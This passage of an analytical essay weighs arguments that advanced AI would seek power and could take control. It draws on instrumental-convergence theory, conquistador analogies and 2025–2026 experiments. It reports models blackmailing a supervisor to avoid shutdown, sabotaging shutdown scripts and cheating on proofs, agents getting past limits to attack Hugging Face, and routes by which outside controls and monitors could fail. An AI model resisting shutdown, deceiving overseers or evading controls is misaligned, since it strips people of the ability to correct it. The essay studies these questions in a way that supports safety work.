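Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anybody wants to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the third claim, and he thinks the usual arguments establish something closer to the first.

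He also objects to counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If nine kinds of sheep-counting in Dreamland took the place of shutdown in the example, there would be twelve outcomes, and staying on would be best with a probability of only 3/12. Counting outcomes would then suggest that developers could make AI safe by telling it about these options. That seems absurd, because a sensible agent wouldn't care how many nearly identical dreams there were. So the number of states on each side isn't good evidence about shutdown.

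Dreamland is a serious problem for counting as a way to forecast behaviour. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's reasoning about particular goals, because counting sheep doesn't help an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi.

Thorstad adds that an agent with good values isn't necessarily lucky to have them. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a crossing than to help her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up wanting to harm her. That was unlikely because of how people grow up, so whether an AI could easily have had bad values depends on its training. His evidence includes a conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, an example from Stuart Russell, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but the agents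 that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they also understood that it was wrong.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, had earlier distinguished similarly between what would be valuable to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would probably help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to make it, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail.

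Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what she would probably do. In a single choice between two options, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the options are. When she has more options or makes a series of choices, he finds three biases. She is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that give her more choices later. The figure of 3/4 comes from the last of these biases.

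An agent that prefers more choices may still risk its life to get them. Gallow supposes that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so random desires will favour it more often than the safe option. He also stresses that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion will say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

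### Replies to the critics

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is true in the idea. He treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it could give to different outcomes. Some resources, such as money, energy or computing power, may widen that range in every direction. Tarsney proves that if they do, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes would choose to have them, and would accept a small enough risk to get them. This goes beyond Gallow's even odds because Tarsney assumes that one of the options helps with every goal.

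Tarsney himself says that real choices seldom look like that. Gaining one ability usually means giving up another, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another kind lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the others sharing the rest. An agent happy with nine of the ten will want the first kind, which guarantees a good outcome. An agent happy with only one will want the second, because the first would give it only an 11 per cent chance of getting that outcome. Without knowing what each agent wants, nobody can say which has chosen more power.

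The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would then be tempted to seek it, unless they were already doing very well or the attempt required great sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the argument may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an AI that could take control, so the forecast depends heavily on the system's capabilities and the obstacles it faces.

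Tarsney allows that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and won't give way.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow without drawing goals at random. If an agent must run for a certain period to achieve its goal, it achieves less when it is shut down early. This follows from the goal itself, however many other goals there are. The reply succeeds, but *The Veto Variable* concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". An AI with a long task has some reason to avoid interruption, just as Thorstad has some reason to rob the bank.

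Two other criticisms concern individual steps. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal, for example whether it just means making success more probable. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, rationality alone would not make an AI keep either a dangerous goal or the maternal care that Geoffrey Hinton hopes for.

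### Goals with a limit

Some goals give an agent little reason to gather resources. Gallow's example is a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the dairy industry first would delay the delivery. Most tasks people give to AI also have a definite end, and often a deadline.

But a limited goal doesn't always produce limited behaviour. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The chance falls to 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent, but never to zero. An agent that only maximises the probability of success, and loses nothing by checking, would keep checking for ever and could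 always use more equipment to do it.

Even a tiny reason not to check changes this. If the agent considered each check as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it would stop after four, since the fifth would reduce the chance of a mistake by only nine in ten million. So the endless checking comes as much from the lack of a competing concern as from the goal. Developers might supply such a concern by giving an AI a mild preference for using less electricity, though they would still have to make sure that the AI had learned it.

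An agent with an unlimited goal, such as making as much money as possible, never has enough, and a small competing concern may not hold it back for long. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI with nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people in other countries. They suggest that AIs might also want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. How much an AI would have to care about people to hold back depends on what it could gain by ignoring them, which could be a great deal if it has an unlimited goal and the means to expand.

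### Harari's "will to survive"

Harari's comparison with mercenaries relied partly on a claim about survival. According to YouTube's automatic transcript of his Davos talk, he said that four billion years of evolution had shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. He added that the last four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". He described no experiments, but several from 2025 are relevant to the claim.

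Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment that Anthropic reported when it released Claude 4. Researchers gave the model invented emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A person might do the same to stay alive. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers in such experiments had removed every ethical way out or nudged the model towards the behaviour they were looking for. Anthropic had not seen the blackmail in real use.

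Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a less dramatic test. Its first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, led to a much larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. A model worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them from the computer one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and went on with the maths. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

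The result is less surprising than it sounds, because these models had been told to finish the problems and had not been told to accept a shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the message added that this instruction took priority over all others.

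Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a user writes anything. This placement may explain why stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent, a result that Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports. Overlooking an instruction there is a problem because developers put many of their rules in the system prompt.

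Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. Its *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

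| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Midway through the task, that the next request would shut it down | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier warning that it must allow this | 84% |
| That shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

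The clearer instructions also worked in all 500 runs each on o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning cited the need to finish its task or at least save its progress. Without the earlier warning, the reasoning in a third of the failures raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the warning, Gemini failed much less often, but this possibility came up in 89 per cent of the failures.

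The fourth row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with a will to survive. A person who resisted a minor operation but calmly accepted execution would be resisting for some reason other than staying alive. The results don't rule out a weak preference for survival, and the models may have realised that nobody was really going to wipe them. Google DeepMind also does not claim that its instructions would work everywhere. When it tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its experiment, they were less effective than its own instructions.

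One commenter on the post thought the models weren't confused, but recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them reach their goal and cared more about explicit instructions. Developers can forbid this one behaviour, but they can't list in advance everything harmful that might help with a task. Another commenter thought the experiment was evidence only of narrow convergence, where a model avoids a particular shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, and not of general convergence, where training has made a model protect itself across many situations. The first commenter replied that an AI only needs to think harder to get from narrow to general convergence, since it will notice that staying on helps with most tasks.

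The two largely agree about what the models did in 2025. The narrow interpretation considerably weakens Harari's claim, because the models seem to have been trying to finish some maths. It is roughly what one should expect if Bostrom's argument is right. An agent that values survival only as a means should resist shutdown while its task is unfinished and stop resisting when it is done, as Gemini did. Encouragingly, another goal, following instructions, proved stronger in these experiments once people stated it clearly, though in ordinary use they often won't have done so.

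Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Palisade's results: the task involved no serious harm, the results came from a single study of one task, most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions eliminated such resistance in Google DeepMind's experiment. These are good reasons to be cautious about a forecast, but the last two are reassuring only if developers remember to give such instructions and the models keep obeying them.

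A fairer test of self-preservation would leave out the unfinished task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one that presents the same decision twice, with the same performance figures. In one version the model is the system in use, which faces termination, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. If the model recommends keeping the current system when it is that system, but replacing it when it is the replacement, its role has influenced its advice. This is a clever way to detect the bias, although a model might also argue for its own side because it has read so many people arguing for theirs.

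Training can produce something like the trait. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained on examples to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. One played a university help-desk assistant during a change of computer accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running, on the grounds that it had built up knowledge of the problems. A judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. The experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary training does, but it shows why the 90 per cent in the example could as easily have been another number.

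*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. The researchers examined 19 studies of eight traits that could lead to a loss of control, and rated how well each study measured what it claimed to measure and whether its findings would hold in real use. None scored highly on the second criterion. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They chose studies partly for their influence, so the sample probably contains too many striking results. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which were much less capable than those of late 2026, and Uuk and colleagues say that it does not refute the theoretical arguments.

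Harari's phrase therefore goes further than the experiments support. Some models have lied, threatened people or broken rules to avoid a shutdown, but no experiment so far has shown that they wanted survival for its own sake. The leaders he describes, who bring in AI to fight their wars, might still have a problem, because an AI army that won't stand down until it has finished its task is dangerous even if it doesn't care about surviving.

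### What conquerors can illustrate

The objection about scarcity also fits the conquerors somewhat poorly, since many of them were not going hungry. The Spaniards who went to the Americas wanted gold to pay debts, buy offices and titles, and live like gentlemen. They illustrate instrumental convergence reasonably well, because people with quite different plans all wanted gold.

In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, then the world's only important source of nutmeg. Its soldiers killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. The shareholders in Amsterdam wanted the profits from a nutmeg monopoly, not a place to live. The company still needed labour for the groves, but it brought in enslaved people from elsewhere, so this need did not protect the islanders.

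Stronger parties don't always take what they can. Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven voyages across the Indian Ocean, some with more than 20,000 men, a force that no port he visited could easily have resisted. He fought occasionally, and once carried off a king from Ceylon, but he did not keep the island. He could have taken much more, but the Ming court had little use for it. The court mainly wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge the emperor and send tribute, and it could get this without governing them. It later decided that the voyages cost too much and stopped them.

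These cases show that a stronger party may want what a weaker one has as a means to some other goal, and that how much it takes depends on that goal. They are a poor guide to how much an AI would want. Many conquerors went home to enjoy what they had won, while others kept going because a rival had won more. An AI that wanted only to compute digits of pi would have neither motive. Whether it ever stopped acquiring computers would depend on whether its goal had a limit and on what it would have to give up to get another one.

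## Whether greater capability is enough to take control

An AI that wanted more computers than people were willing to give it would still have to get hold of them. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues from history that a single system could do this against everyone's wishes with much less power than the rest of the world combined. Some people have assumed it would need more than that. His examples are three campaigns from the early sixteenth century that largely succeeded: about 500 Spaniards set out to conquer the Aztec empire, fewer than 200 set out to conquer the Incas, and a thousand or so Portuguese seized ports around the Indian Ocean.

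Kokotajlo wrote this for AI Impacts, before he worked at OpenAI. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases were suggestive about AI but proved nothing.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico without permission in 1519, with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. On his way inland, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan rose and drove him out with heavy losses. He returned for the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.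 The city, which had between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders, fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men, just as a civil war was ending. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed him, gave orders through him for some months and then killed him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted only the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean trade. His enemies were familiar with gunpowder and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

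Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and sailed away. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

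He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with few resources, only a moderate lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place, and infighting. By analogy, better software for drones, hacking and propaganda might be enough for an AI to take control, without miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything. He suggests imagining a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers turn out to be in charge.

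### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo concluded that he had not cherry-picked his cases. He had never heard of Afonso when he began. He predicted from the other two cases that a third such conqueror would exist, looked for one and found Afonso. He also thought the conquistadors had not failed often.

The prediction was a good idea, but he was looking for a successful conqueror, so his search left out quite a few men who failed and died in swamps.

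| Expedition | Force | Local conflict it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at the landing | Tlaxcala and other states against the Aztecs | Took the capital |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca civil war, and subject peoples against the Incas | Took the empire, though some Incas held out until 1572 |
| Afonso, Indian Ocean, 1507–15 | Usually about 1,000 | Hindu allies against the sultan who held Goa | Took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz; failed at Aden |
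| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 went inland | None that he managed to use | Four men came back |
| Hernando de Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 | Feuds between towns, which he joined only briefly | He died, about half his men reached Mexico, and no colony remained |

Narváez was the captain who had failed to arrest Cortés. He and de Soto had horses, steel and years of experience in the Americas, and de Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru. But they found no empire whose subjects wanted to be rid of it, and no ruler whose capture would give them control of a working government. The Maya of Yucatán had no single ruler either. Spaniards first tried to conquer them in 1527, had all left by 1535, and did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

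Kokotajlo wrote "occasionally", so failures don't refute him. But they suggest that the condition of the invaded society mattered at least as much as the invaders' skill.

### Disease

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, thought Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and other diseases from across the Atlantic, and their numbers eventually fell by about 90 per cent. Barnett doubted that a society could keep a chain of command after losing so many people. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that an empire reduced to a tenth of its strength would still have far outnumbered 500 men. Still, he added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later read three long histories and withdrew it.

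The order of events partly supports each side. Cortés reached the centre of the empire without help from disease, since he had been living in Tenochtitlan since November 1519 and smallpox came to Mexico in 1520, with the force that had orders to arrest him. But the city's inhabitants drove him out before the epidemic reached them. By the time he returned, smallpox had killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had beaten him. It had also killed leaders in Tlaxcala, and by his own account Cortés helped to choose successors among his allies, so the disease may have helped him politically even where it struck his own side. The 90 per cent figure covers about a century of repeated epidemics, so it greatly overstates the losses by 1521.

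One of Kokotajlo's reasons for changing his mind again was that Cortés seemed to have ruled Mexico for months, through the captive Moctezuma, before anyone fell ill. Kokotajlo had read this account in William Prescott's history from the 1840s, which relied heavily on the letters Cortés sent to the king of Spain. Cortés had broken the law by going to Mexico, and he needed the king to believe that Moctezuma had surrendered the empire at once, so that the later war would count as putting down a rebellion. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Cortés invented the surrender and that Moctezuma stayed in control for most of those months. If Restall is right, the Spaniards never held Mexico before the epidemic, so nobody knows whether 500 men could have held it without one.

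Afonso is weaker evidence against Barnett than he first appears, because he took ports but left the inland empires alone. That is roughly what one would expect where no epidemic had weakened the local population. The caveat was reasonable, and Kokotajlo probably should have kept it.

### The allies' war

Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), disputes the idea that a handful of Spaniards carried out the conquest. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades. It fought Cortés too, then joined him. When he retreated there in July 1520 with a few hundred exhausted men, the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed his force. One of their commanders, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to side with the Aztecs, but other leaders overruled him. Thousands of Tlaxcalans later carried the timbers of thirteen small warships over the mountains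 to the lake, where the ships helped cut off the island city's food. The Tlaxcalans saw the war as their own, and believed they were winning it with Spanish help.

In Peru, the Huanca people backed Pizarro against the Incas, who had conquered them a few generations earlier. Around 1560, Huanca lords asked a Spanish court for compensation, presenting knotted-cord records of the men, llamas and maize they had supplied.

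Kokotajlo agrees that the conquests depended on diplomacy, but his description of them seems odd given that only about one in a hundred of the soldiers who attacked Tenochtitlan was Spanish. A large, mostly local coalition defeated the Aztecs. It is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling everyone else. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the divisions among the Spaniards and took control instead, and he thinks the Spaniards' cunning is part of the answer. Their position also improved over time, because ships kept bringing more Spaniards while epidemics kept killing their allies. Tlaxcala kept its own government under the Spanish crown, but most of the other allies got less in return for their help.

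The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), looks at places where neither epidemics nor a collapsing empire helped Europeans. Before the industrial age, he argues, they had no general military advantage over the large states of Asia and Africa. They survived there mostly by deferring to local rulers and by keeping to the sea, which those rulers cared less about. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor in the 1680s, it lost, and its envoys had to beg for pardon and pay a fine. Seventy years later the company gained control of Bengal. Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of around 50,000, but one of that army's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed beforehand that much of it would not fight. Clive then made Mir Jafar ruler, and within a decade the company was collecting Bengal's taxes.

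So the newcomers generally won by joining an existing conflict, as Vortigern's Saxons are supposed to have done. Where they found no conflict, or couldn't make use of it, a moderate lead in weapons and experience gained them little. This lesson is narrower than Kokotajlo's, but it isn't reassuring, because human societies are rarely without conflicts.

### What carries over to AI

An AI would have some advantages that Cortés lacked. Spain needed twenty years to raise a soldier and a couple of months to ship him, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can quickly copy an AI system with all its skills. AIs that start as one in a hundred might not stay so outnumbered for long. An AI would also need less help to understand the people around it. Cortés could hardly have made an alliance without Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya. A system trained on human writing has already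 learned the languages, the laws and a good deal about who dislikes whom.

An AI would be harder to supply than the Spaniards were, which is a difference in humanity's favour. The Spaniards could live on maize, which farmers had to keep growing to feed themselves. An AI needs chips, which wear out and come from a few very complex factories, and electricity from grids that people maintain. Its supporters could not get these just by marching into a city. But people need the grid too, so they might be slow to cut the AI's power if that meant cutting their own, and robots may eventually do some of the maintenance. Until then, a takeover that stopped people from going to work could also stop the AI.

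The defenders' knowledge matters a great deal. Atahualpa had heard nothing about the conquest of Mexico, and he came to the meeting with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. Four years later the Incas had learned to trap horsemen in narrow valleys, and they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but by then the Spaniards held Cuzco and could defend it. The Mapuche of Chile learned in time. Lautaro, a young captive who looked after the horses of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, escaped and taught his people to fight cavalry. They killed Valdivia in 1553, and most of their country stayed independent for another three centuries.

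People have discussed a machine takeover since Samuel Butler's letter of 1863, and they can test AI systems before relying on them, so they know far more than Atahualpa did. Whether they are more like Lautaro depends on how well the tests predict what a more capable system would do, and reward hacking makes that uncertain.

An AI would also need human allies, as the Spanish needed the Tlaxcalans against the Aztecs. The obvious candidates are governments and companies that want an advantage over a rival. Their decision to help could be reasonable, as it was for the Tlaxcalans, who knew their enemy and could not have foreseen the next fifty years of epidemics and immigration. But no epidemic would weaken an AI's allies after the victory, so anyone who uses this analogy has to explain how the AI would become more powerful than the people who had helped it.

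### Capability without power

Having an ability and being in a position to use it are different things, which is one reason that elephants don't rule over moths. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build their view of AI on this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI systems will probably go on becoming more capable indefinitely, and they describe the feared catastrophe as two steps:

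1. More capable AI systems acquire more power.
2. Powerful AI systems escape human control.

People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a highly capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure that it would share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. Many of their methods come from older fields. In computer security, the rule of "least privilege" gives a program only the access its task requires. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and regulators added more of them after a sudden crash in 2010. Engineers can also make actions reversible and use simple, reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. By the standard of least privilege, Moctezuma gave the Spaniards too much access when he lodged several hundred armed men in a palace in the middle of his capital.

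Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be careful for their own sake. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The companies that developed self-driving cars had to spend years on real roads, and they say the careful companies have done better than the reckless ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

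This is a useful correction to arguments that go straight from intelligence to control. It is less convincing about a system that behaves well only because it is still weak, as Machiavelli feared was true of John Hawkwood. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with the help of AI. They may be right, but the robot that steals paperclips is the easy case because its owner discovers the theft.

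They expect that AI will never be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That may well be true, but Cortés won allies in Mexico without doing this. The Tlaxcalans already wanted to defeat the Aztecs, so he only had to be useful to them.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans and may destroy them. Like some of Russell's critics, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that intelligence has no single scale. The group replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which cites a spoof paper by Ben Garfinkel and others that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. A snake may be longer than a person but also thinner, so "larger" has no exact meaning, yet a jumbo jet is larger than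 a person.

The argument about adoption is more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts adopt new software very slowly. In its reply, the AI Futures Project says it thinks the boldest users set the pace, not the average ones. In July 2025, after an update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler", millions of people kept asking it questions. The two sides also disagree about how much doctors rely on AI. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12 per cent used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and say that much of doctors' other use was for chores such as transcribing notes.

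An AI trying to take control would get much more power from a few bold users who control weapons or data centres than from a hundred million cautious users such as doctors. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI because much of it is secret and it needs its own analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that this leaves out the centre of any arms race. The objection is strong, since every conquest in Kokotajlo's essay was military. Harari expects leaders to trust AI too much in military matters. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI had a partnership with NATO by November 2026.

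The AI Futures Project uses a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens to explain why it thinks outside controls would eventually fail. Mickens divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else, and says a good password will protect you from everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. The group thinks a superintelligence would be like Mossad, so the sensible plan is to make sure it never wants to attack.

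The joke blurs the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw. Mossad's officers are presumably clever, but they also have a state that pays for their drones and supplies their passports. Equally clever people with no state behind them could do much less, just as the lawyer in the village could do little without the courts. The comparison assumes that the AI has already acquired power, which is the point in dispute.

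The reply's point about spies is stronger. An intelligence agency can't rely on passwords alone because its staff already have access, so it also has to consider whether they are loyal. Checks on loyalty can fail too. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests in that time. An AI agent that runs a company's computers is also an insider. Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires, would limit the damage it could do, but the most useful agents are the ones with the most access.

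### Evidence from 2026

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let today's systems run data centres, weapons or governments on their own. They still disagreed about systems that match the best humans at nearly everything. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect outside controls to fail as AI passes that level, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such systems are too far off to plan for.

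The statement also forecast that in early 2029 the world would look basically as it did in 2025, and that AI systems would not be able to discover new science independently. Eleven months later, in October 2026, OpenAI contradicted the forecast for mathematics by publishing solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems, along with many others. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that the model used an average of about three hours of computing per question.

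This shows that capabilities grew faster than either camp had expected, but it is weaker evidence about power. Very little outside the computer slows an AI down when it writes a proof, because it doesn't need a permit or customers and a wrong proof hurts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, since they never predicted that capabilities would stall. That is consistent, but it means people have to test the view on cases where AI systems tried to get past a limit.

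The attack on Hugging Face was such a case. In computer networks, capability leads to power in few steps, because a system that can find a flaw can often exploit it at once. The agents got past OpenAI's limits, which is evidence against the idea that control is fairly easy. But no one has reported that they gained lasting control of anything important, and investigators were soon reading their messages.

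*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a standard for claims about people who use AI to concentrate power, and it suits these cases too. Under this standard, anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it would fail. In Peru, correction failed because the Spaniards held the capital, had local allies and could expect more ships. It worked at Hugging Face, at least that time. With a more capable system, correction might fail because the system had copied itself where nobody was looking, or because people depended on it too much to switch it off.

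In November Zvi wrote that AI systems able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. He reported that computer failures were increasing too. People blamed most of them on AI overloading a system or a hurried security fix crashing it, not on an attack. Such failures suggest that the infrastructure is fragile, which would help an attacker. But Zvi relies mostly on trends in capability, and past conquerors also needed cooperation from people on the inside.

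Narayanan and Kapoor still defend their view, but Narayanan (2026), in a July talk called *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that it holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. They had already conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if this happened. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* found that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. The essay describes its findings as early evidence and rests on two case studies, so it can't support much confidence about 2027. Even without self-improvement, the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on hold only while people choose to keep them, and a government that thinks it is losing a war may abandon them.

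Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the companies disclose more, and spreading power more widely. The plan, which Semafor calls *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China. More time helps defenders only if they learn something from it. For example, eleven years passed between the fall of Tenochtitlan and Pizarro's meeting with Atahualpa, but nobody told the Incas about the Aztecs' defeat.

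## Whether division, law and trade would restrain the stronger party

Even a large advantage in ability might not lead to a takeover if AI systems had quarrels of their own, or if law and trade gave them reasons to leave people alone. The Spaniards who conquered Peru were soon killing each other. In 1538 Francisco Pizarro's brother Hernando executed Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's former partner, after a war over the city of Cuzco. Three years later Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro at home in Lima. People who compare AI to conquerors usually leave out such quarrels and treat the stronger party as a single side.

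### Whether AIs would form one side

The cleverest tenth of humanity might be able to defeat everybody else if they joined forces, but nobody worries about this. A clever surgeon in Lagos and a clever tax lawyer in Ohio don't think of themselves as on the same side, and each has more to gain from their neighbours than from an alliance with other clever people. Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AIs underestimate how varied AIs will be. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he also predicts that better coordination technology will not favour AIs much over humans. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines some AIs trying to win elections for a political party while others try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. Systems like these would often work against each other.

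However, a company can run a million copies of one model, which it can't do with the surgeon. Whether the copies would unite depends partly on their goals. They share a goal if each is trying to increase the number of paperclips in the world, but they may compete if each is trying to get a high score for itself. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped each other even when this put them at some disadvantage, but Google DeepMind's Gemini agents split over whether to cheat on mathematical proofs, and some reported the cheats.

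Even if AIs did quarrel, people might not benefit. Manco Inca, who led the resistance to the Spaniards from the mountains, sheltered several of Pizarro's killers. In about 1544 they stabbed him to death, apparently hoping to earn a pardon. The Spaniards fought each other on and off until 1554 but still kept Peru. Rivalry could also make an AI more dangerous, because an AI that feared a rival might seize data centres before it was sure of winning. An early attack would be more likely to fail, but people could suffer badly in the fighting whoever won.

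### Law without goodwill

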